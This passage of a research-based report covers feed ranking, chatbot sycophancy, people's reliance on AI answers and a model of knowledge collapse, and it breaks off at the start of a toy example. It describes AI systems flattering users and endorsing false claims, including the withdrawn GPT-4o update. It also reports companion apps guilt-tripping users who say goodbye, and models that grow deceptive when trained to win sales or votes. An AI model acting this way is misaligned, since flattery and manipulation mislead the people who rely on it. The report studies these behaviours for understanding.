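Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm is on. Time spent was therefore a poor measure of what people said they wanted to read.

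Ranking tweets by what users say they want can also limit their exposure to opposing views. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the other party and attacks on the reader's own side dropped out. Attacks on the other party stayed about as common.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a longer experiment in which 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds on the social network Bluesky for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people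 found toxic posts. Their posting, liking and sharing did not change detectably.

Ranking also affects how much professional reporting people see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023, news organisations supplied 27% of the posts in chronological feeds on X (formerly Twitter) but only 11% in algorithmic ones. Most of the lost share went to political activists and entertainment accounts.

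### Does changing the feed change people's minds?

Three large field experiments have tested this. Gauthier and colleagues paid X users to switch the site's algorithm on or off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025) used an LLM to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down people's feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) tried five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some of these rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added articles from 95 credible news sources.

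| Experiment | People and length | Detectable effect | No detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 people, 10 days | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, on a scale of 100 | Likes, reposts, time on X |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 people, 10 days | 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party | Likes, reposts, time on X |
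| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | 1,206 people, 7 weeks | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | Dislike of the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | 3,759 people, 7 weeks | None on political views | Dislike of the other party |
| Stray and colleagues, five rankings combined | 9,386 people, 6 months | Dislike of the other party down 0.03 standard deviations | News knowledge, well-being |

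The contrast between switching X's algorithm on and switching it off may explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, found no effect. On X, people who tried the algorithm began following conservative activists it had shown them, and anyone who follows an account keeps seeing its posts after the algorithm is off. Another possible explanation for the contrast is that people who deliberately choose the chronological feed, which only about a quarter of participants had been using beforehand, react differently.

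Most of these results measure political feeling, and disliking the other party less does not make someone better informed. The null result on news knowledge is more relevant, and it suggests that modest improvements to a feed add little to what people know. It doesn't show that engagement ranking is harmless, because people in the control group had already used these platforms for years.

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) reports a direct test of how ranking posts affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Five hundred Americans first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 stated their beliefs, read a feed of three of these posts and stated their beliefs again. To imitate personalised engagement ranking, one of five groups saw posts approved by people who shared their politics. This group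 ended up with the least accurate and most polarised beliefs, although its members thought well of the posts. A ranking designed to improve accuracy did so on some topics.

*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) reports effects that varied greatly from topic to topic, and it used a very small feed of three posts. Engagement ranking clearly changes what people see, but the evidence that it makes their beliefs less accurate is much weaker.

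### How approval turns into sycophancy

Chatbots can learn to please people through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method described earlier. Raters typically choose between two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before this training.

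Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how a slight bias in the raters' choices can become a large one in the chatbot's answers. Suppose a user writes, "I think antibiotics will clear up my cold." One answer agrees, and the other explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses. Raters prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder. The usual model of such choices converts that percentage into a gap between the two scores:

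score gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

Training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer:

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / penalty weight)

If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training and the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds that it agrees with the user are now e^2, or about 7.4 to 1, which means it agrees 88% of the time. Raters preferred agreement only 55% of the time, but training pushes the chatbot toward the higher-scoring answer instead of matching the raters' split.

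The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

| Raters who prefer the agreeable answer | Penalty weight | Agreeable answers before training | Agreeable answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 50% | 88% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 50% | 73% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 50% | 98% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 5% | 28% |
| 45% | 0.1 | 50% | 12% |

The last row is the hopeful case, because if raters lean slightly toward the correction, the same process makes the chatbot much more willing to correct people. The fourth row suggests that sycophancy should be mildest where the model has already learned the correct answer and rarely gives the agreeable one.

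The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, and that training runs until it reaches the mathematical optimum. It also assumes that nothing else, such as a separate reward for accuracy, offsets the effect. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a commercial chatbot, so the 88% illustrates the mechanism and does not predict any real model's behaviour.

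When there are many possible answers, optimisation favours agreement if agreeable answers are overrepresented among those with the highest scores. A few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can be enough to cause this, even if corrections score better on average. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried.

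Similar drift can occur without training the chatbot further. Some systems draft several replies and send the highest-scoring one. The persuasive chatbot, for example, chose among at least 12 drafts. If 5% of drafts are flattering and flattering drafts always score highest, a system that picks from 12 drafts will send a flattering reply 46% of the time.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising absurd business plans and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

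In its account of the episode, published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

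Shapira and colleagues consider such accounts consistent with their mechanism, but note that these accounts don't isolate a cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, and outsiders cannot rerun the training with the thumbs-up data left out. The case is stronger evidence that approval ratings can mislead a developer, because the people in the trial liked the update but the public found the problem within days.

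### What agreement does to people's judgement

A sycophantic chatbot can assure people that they behaved well, as well as agree with their false statements. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged that the poster was in the wrong, the models' answers contradicted that judgement 51% of the time.

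In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these results.

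A sycophantic chatbot can also mislead people by supplying only evidence that fits what they already think. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked people to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they had to be even. If someone guessed that the numbers must rise by two, a chatbot could offer 8, 10, 12, which follows the real rule but also fits the wrong guess. Among people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the share among people who used an ordinary chatbot. People who used the ordinary chatbot did no better than those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm whatever they believed.

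People may not notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners worked on technical problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot, and the great majority could not tell the two apart. One participant rated a chatbot as unreliable because it had blamed a fault on overfitting (a model learning its training examples too closely), while the participant still believed the fault had a different cause.

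The results on political attitudes depend on how strongly the chatbot flatters. In one experiment, Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain (cited in Naveed and Fain, 2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*). But the chatbots that changed attitudes were explicitly instructed to agree or disagree. Standard models had no effect on attitudes in that research (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*).

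#### An experiment that found the opposite

Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 Americans make decisions in 30 kinds of task, from investing money to estimating a tax bill. Before each decision, people said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then talked with a chatbot for about three minutes, and in others they decided alone.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, an ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with decisions people made alone. It did so even though it gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% expected the chatbot to push these people further apart. In tasks with a right answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not drive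 them apart.

A biased adviser can still be informative. Someone who hears five arguments for their plan and three against it may never have thought of those three objections. People may also allow for the bias, as an employer does when reading a glowing reference. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who rarely used it.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled because they rest on different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot at all. Sycophantic advice can be worse than candid advice and still be better than none. The subject probably matters too. A chatbot can tell users a good deal about tax that they don't know, but when they ask about a quarrel, it has only their side of the story.

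The damage therefore depends on what the chatbot replaces. Someone who would otherwise have asked a frank friend loses that frankness, while someone who would have asked nobody may benefit. Friends may also become less appealing over time, since *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that conversation with other people seems worse by comparison.

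### How sycophantic are current models?

Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, under several sets of instructions. One test measured how often the model agreed with a user's opinion on contested questions in language research. In another, the model answered factual questions, then a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer.

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accurate under pressure |
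|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The second column matters more for public knowledge, because agreeing with an opinion on a contested question is not necessarily an error. Adding one paragraph of instructions raised accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points, so without those instructions the model was giving wrong answers to many questions it could answer correctly.

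Almost 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and satisfying than the others. It also made people more likely to lose confidence in their opinions, but the versions did not differ detectably in how much they changed opinions or improved the final emails.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, those models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones, so any pressure toward flattery has not produced a steady rise.

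### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Developers can also train a model directly on whether an audience chooses its message over a competitor's. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did this with two small open models that wrote sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts, using other LLMs as the audience.

As the models got better at winning sales, votes and engagement, their messages became less honest. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The models had been instructed to stay truthful. The falsehoods were a side effect of making the models more successful, as they seem to have been in the experiments on political persuasion.

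These are relative increases, so even the largest could start from a small number of false posts. The simulated audience is a bigger limitation, because real customers can return a product and real voters can hear from an opponent who exposes the lie. The experiment shows what the incentive can do to a model when such checks are absent.

Real products have milder versions of this incentive. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence its answers. Outsiders could look for bias toward advertisers by comparing answers with and without ads. OpenAI also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. That claim is harder to check from outside, and it is the one relevant to sycophancy, because a company that sells advertising earns more when people keep chatting.

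Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, depend even more on people coming back. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies were manipulative, such as those that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss. In experiments, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This is good evidence of engagement-seeking, but it does not show that users left with false beliefs.

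### Could the market reward accuracy instead?

If bad advice eventually disappoints people, a company that wants to keep customers for years has reason to make its systems accurate, not just to win immediate approval. Some evidence from social media suggests that a platform can improve its content without losing users. Bluesky users with a feed designed to reduce toxic content enjoyed the site more after the election than those with the engagement-based feed. In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2, but increased use of X by 0.32.

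People may also tire of flattery. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less keen to use it again. People who received the manipulative goodbyes also said they were more likely to abandon the app. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some missed its warmth, which is hard to separate from its tendency to agree.

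The ratings suggest that people like about as much agreement as they already get. In one experiment they gave lower ratings to a chatbot that was more flattering than usual, and in another to a chatbot that was more candid than usual. If so, competition would discourage developers from making their chatbots either extremely flattering or much more candid.

Developers can act without waiting for customers to complain. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to the tests a model must pass before release. Such a test would probably catch another failure that obvious, but it is less certain to catch a model that changes its answer to a factual question after a user objects for the third time. GPT-5.4-mini still did this often in 2026.

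Optimising for long-term satisfaction also discourages false answers only where people find out that the answers were false. Someone who relies on a chatbot's wrong tax estimate will be corrected by the tax office, but someone whose chatbot wrongly assures them that a quarrel was their sister's fault may never learn otherwise, and may still rate the answer highly years later.

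## Do people check less when an AI supplies the answer?

A chatbot's error does little damage if people check the answer before relying on it, but in experiments they often don't. When researchers planted wrong answers in a chatbot, most participants who consulted it gave those answers as their own.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which leaves the person in charge of the reasoning. For example, a shopper surrenders by ordering the phone a chatbot recommends without wondering why it recommended that one.

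### Planted wrong answers

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. People solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

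| Condition in the first experiment | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
| AI available, with a wrong answer | 31.5% |

The figure of about 80% overstates how often the AI misled people, because many of them would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy of 14.3 percentage points is a better measure, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot's wrong answers affected only the people who read them, they lowered accuracy by about 27 points in those cases (14.3 / 0.528). On the same assumption, right answers raised accuracy by about 46 points, so even an AI that was right only 40% of the time would have improved the average score on these puzzles.

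People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0%, compared with 65.3% without access), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not detectably less confident.

Across all the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer accepted it 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. The acceptance rate is lower than in the first experiment partly because the pooled data include people who received payment and feedback. Shaw and Nave count every accepted wrong answer as surrender, but some of these people may have thought about the puzzle and made the same mistake themselves.

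#### Time pressure, payment and personality

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice, which they did 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. But hurried people who rejected that advice often failed to find the right answer themselves.

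In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overruled 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. The same participants received both the payment and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

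People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking, or scored higher on a short intelligence test, were less likely to accept them. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching people to distrust AI would improve their judgement.

### Saying "I don't know"

People who cannot check an answer can still say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI changes how willing people are to say so. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and an AI model that got nearly all of them wrong.

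Access to the AI reduced the share of questions that people declined to answer from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. The other three experiments also tested whether money made a difference. Paid participants won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, like the AI summaries above search results.

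| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Among all unpaid participants, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Payment helped a little, but people with AI still declined to answer far less often than those without it. In the fourth experiment, the percentages imply that paid participants lost an average of about half a cent per question without AI and 6 cents with it.

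Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that, and those used to a good chatbot had some reason to expect a good answer, since newer models often got most of the same questions right.

The confidence ratings suggest that people's mistake was to overestimate the AI. In the third experiment, unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so they had a fair idea of how little they knew. Those with AI rated their confidence at 76 and got 10% right. Choosing to answer would have been sensible if they had really had a 76% chance of being right.

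People can correct that mistake if they find out when the AI is wrong, as some participants did with the always-wrong assistant that Jones and colleagues tested. Finding out is harder when an assistant is usually right, because its errors are rare. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an assistant of this kind.

### Do people open the sources?

Many AI answers now come with links that should make checking easier, but few people use them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used Pew Research Center's browsing data from March 2025 to study AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts on many of its results pages. People opened a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

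The researchers counted only the first three cited sources, so the 1% figure may be slightly low. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* describes a user-experience study in which people clicked links in the summary more often, 7.4% of the time on desktop computers and 19% on phones.

Browsing data can't prove that the summaries caused people to click less, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question. Agarwal and Sen (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026) therefore ran an experiment with 1,065 American Chrome users who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid the summaries and moved the other results up.

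On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks per search on ordinary results, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose summaries were hidden. Visible summaries also made people 33% more likely to click nothing. PPC Land reports slightly higher figures from a June 2026 revision, 39.8% and 34.5%. About 42% of searches triggered a summary, so the summaries removed roughly one click for every ten searches.

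People were no less satisfied with their searches when the summaries were hidden. But the summaries reduced visits to publishers' sites, which could eventually leave fewer new pages for AI to summarise.

People used to open some websites only to find an answer, such as a pharmacy's closing time, so fewer clicks don't always mean less checking. Neither study measured whether people ended up with less accurate beliefs. But a page of search results can show that sources disagree, and a reader who stops at a single summary may never find out.

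### How often are the answers wrong?

In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 45% of more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant problem. Factual errors appeared in 20% of answers and poor sourcing in 31%. Poor sourcing makes an answer harder for readers to check, even if the answer is true.

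Newer results are more mixed. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions about foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, though Russia had shelled it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly rejected the false claims and did better than the search engines. AI summaries in search results also rejected the claims most of the time, but did worse than the chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of searching may therefore be better protected from this kind of falsehood, even without checking the answer.

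That same month, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction.

The charity also asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and no model repeated the main false claims about the sensitive subjects. But some models presented outdated information as current. Others described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A voter who relied on such an answer could arrive at a polling station without the right document.

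These tests do not give a single error rate for chatbots. NewsGuard builds its questions around known falsehoods, so its results are weak evidence of how often chatbots get questions on cooking or grammar wrong.

#### Fewer warnings

Chatbots used to decline more questions, which gave people a reason to look elsewhere. Before the 2024 UK general election, Google's Gemini often refused to answer questions about it, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. In NewsGuard's tests, leading chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained access to live web search (beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*).

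Citations only partly replace that warning. NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek gave a false figure and cited Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, which belongs to a network of fake news sites. A reader who opened the Sputnik link might recognise the outlet and become suspicious, but would need to investigate AmigoNews.net further.

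### When is it sensible not to check?

Nobody has time to check everything, and doing so would remove much of the benefit of asking an AI. A person gains from checking an answer when

probability of an error × loss from the error > cost of checking

Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs someone $100 and checking an answer costs $2. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, relying on it without checking costs an average of $10 per question, so checking is worthwhile. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the average falls to $1, and checking costs more than it saves. The break-even point is an error rate of 2%.

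The table assumes that people follow this rule and that a check always catches an error.

| AI's error rate | Does the person check? | Errors that get through | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 0% | 2 |
| 3% | Yes | 0% | 2 |
| 1.9% | No | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 1% | No | 1% | 1 |
| 0.1% | No | 0.1% | 0.1 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the share of answers with unnoticed errors rises from 0% to 1%. The person is still better off, because the average loss falls from 2 to 1. A rise in unnoticed errors therefore doesn't prove that people are using AI badly.

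This odd result depends on good checks. If a check catches only half of all errors, a person facing a 10% error rate should still check, but 5% of the answers will be wrong anyway. If the AI's error rate then falls to 1% and the person stops checking, only 1% of the answers will be wrong.

Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender can be the best choice when an AI is more reliable than the person using it. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said that "turning off thought can be a good thing" in many cases, but not in high-stakes settings such as education and health care. Some of their results also fit the idea that surrender can be a sensible choice. Most participants lost nothing by answering wrongly, so they had little reason to check the AI's answers. People overruled wrong advice about twice as often when right answers earned money and feedback revealed the AI's errors.

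People can follow the rule and still choose badly if they misjudge the probability of an error, as the participants with the film questions did. Knowing the overall error rate is not enough to prevent this, because an AI that is wrong 1% of the time in general might be wrong 20% of the time about rules that changed last month. Someone who applies the 1% figure to every question will skip checks where they are most needed.

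### Why society may need more checking

The rule counts only one person's losses. Suppose that 1,000 people ask an AI the same question, and there is a 1% chance it gives them all the same wrong answer. Each person expects to lose 1 by not checking, which is less than the 2 that a check costs, so nobody checks. Together they expect to lose 1,000, and they would avoid nearly all of that loss if one person checked and told the others.

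Warning other people who received the same mistake is also difficult. When a reader reports a mistake in a newspaper, the paper can publish a correction. Someone who finds a mistake in a private conversation with a chatbot usually doesn't know who else received it.

Shared errors are harder to notice. If 1,000 people use separate sources that are each wrong 1% of the time, about 10 of them will be wrong and the other 990 could correct them. If all 1,000 rely on one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 99% chance that they are all right and a 1% chance that they are all wrong. The average number of mistaken people is 10 in both cases, but when everyone is wrong, nobody will hear a different answer from a friend. Real chatbots fall between these extremes, because they vary their answers and people also use other sources.

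One advantage of shared errors is that a developer can correct an answer for everyone at once. Organisations such as Full Fact can look for errors on behalf of people who have no reason to check for themselves. This works only if the correction reaches the model, and the charity's tests show that sometimes it does not.

### Checking less and losing the skill

A person who checks less can start checking again if the AI becomes less reliable, as long as they still know how. Losing the skill or never learning it would be more serious. For example, someone who cannot work with fractions will not notice when a chatbot gets them wrong.

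*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, on what happens when AI help stops. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5, which had the correct answers. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. Other participants worked without AI throughout.

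| Final three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI was available, which largely fixed this flaw. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 percentage points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

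How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of participants with AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people gave up more easily because instant answers may make ordinary effort feel slow, and because people who rarely struggle through a problem may not learn what they are capable of. A simpler explanation for some of the lower scores may be lack of practice, since participants without AI had just practised on the earlier problems and many of those with it had not. In that case, the AI users would have missed a chance to learn rather than lost an ability.

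Participants took the final test immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, so we don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Liu and colleagues cite other experiments with students that had similar results. High school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also reports that students retained less maths, and links this to students handing over the reasoning itself to AI. The pattern varied with age and supervision.

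There is less evidence about experienced adults. Shaw and Nave cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, as do Liu and colleagues. It suggested that the doctors' unaided performance declined after they began working with AI, but it was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the decline. Researchers would have to follow people for months or years, and regularly test them without AI, to find out whether everyday use weakens their ability to spot a wrong answer.

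## Could reduced human effort drain the knowledge AI depends on?

People who solve a problem themselves sometimes leave something useful for others, such as a forum answer, a corrected encyclopedia article or a report of an unusual medical case. LLMs get much of their knowledge from such material. If AI advice makes this work unnecessary, each person may be better off while the shared stock of knowledge goes out of date.

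Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this possibility mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In the model's worst case, which they call knowledge collapse, a community's general knowledge eventually vanishes even though AI still gives everyone accurate personal advice.

### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

General knowledge is useful to a whole community, while context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation. A doctor needs to know both how a disease works and what symptoms the patient has. The two kinds of knowledge are complements, so each makes the other more valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge.

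The same effort often solves a person's own problem and produces knowledge that others could use. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix their own system, but also learns something that would help other engineers. The engineer gains little from helping others, so that benefit hardly affects how hard they work.

In the model, AI supplies only context-specific advice, such as how to repair the engineer's system. The engineer would have investigated mainly to find this out, so it makes sense for them to investigate less. The community then misses what it would have learned from the investigation.

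### The equations

The model measures knowledge as precision, which is high when people's errors tend to be small. In simplified notation, a person's context-specific knowledge is

Y = s + be + A

where s is what they know already, e is their effort, b is how much they learn from each unit of effort, and A is the precision of the AI's advice. Their payoff is

payoff = gP(X) + cP(X)P(Y) − e^α / α

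Here X is the community's general knowledge, and P is the probability that a prediction of a given precision is close enough to be useful. General knowledge alone is worth g, also knowing about one's own situation adds c, and the last term is the cost of effort. Because P(X) multiplies P(Y), learning about one's own situation brings little benefit when general knowledge is scarce. Each increase in Y also helps less than the one before, so precise AI advice reduces the reward for effort.

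General knowledge then changes according to

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + hNe) + D

where N is the number of people who pool what they learn, and h is how much general knowledge each unit of effort yields. D represents change in the world, such as a new disease or financial product, which makes old knowledge less useful. Without effort, X shrinks toward zero.

### When does knowledge collapse?

The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which halving the reward would cut effort by about 94%.

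The threshold is 4 because of how effort changes when general knowledge (X) is nearly gone. The effort needed to maintain that knowledge is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than the effort needed as X falls, and the remaining knowledge drains away.

Below 4, a community that starts with any general knowledge settles at a positive level. More precise AI lowers that level but does not create a trap.

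Above 4, the outcome depends on whether AI's accuracy exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, the model has three steady states, or levels at which knowledge stays constant: zero, a high level, and an unstable level between them. A community's knowledge moves to the high level if it starts above the middle one, and falls to zero if it starts below. As AI becomes more accurate, the middle level rises and the high level falls until they meet at the threshold. Past the threshold, knowledge falls to zero in every community, so a small improvement in AI that crosses it could eventually cause a large loss.

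Better pooling of knowledge, by contrast, raises the high level, lowers the middle one and lets a community tolerate more precise AI. But the benefit grows slowly. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in N raises the threshold by about the same amount.

More precise AI advice can therefore improve people's lives up to a point and harm them beyond it. Under a mild technical condition, this holds even when the elasticity is below 4, because effort and long-run welfare both approach zero as AI precision grows without limit.

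### A toy version

The following example illustrates the tipping point, but it is not the paper's model. Let K be a community's knowledge. Each period, 80% of it survives, and people add 0.2 if they make an effort:

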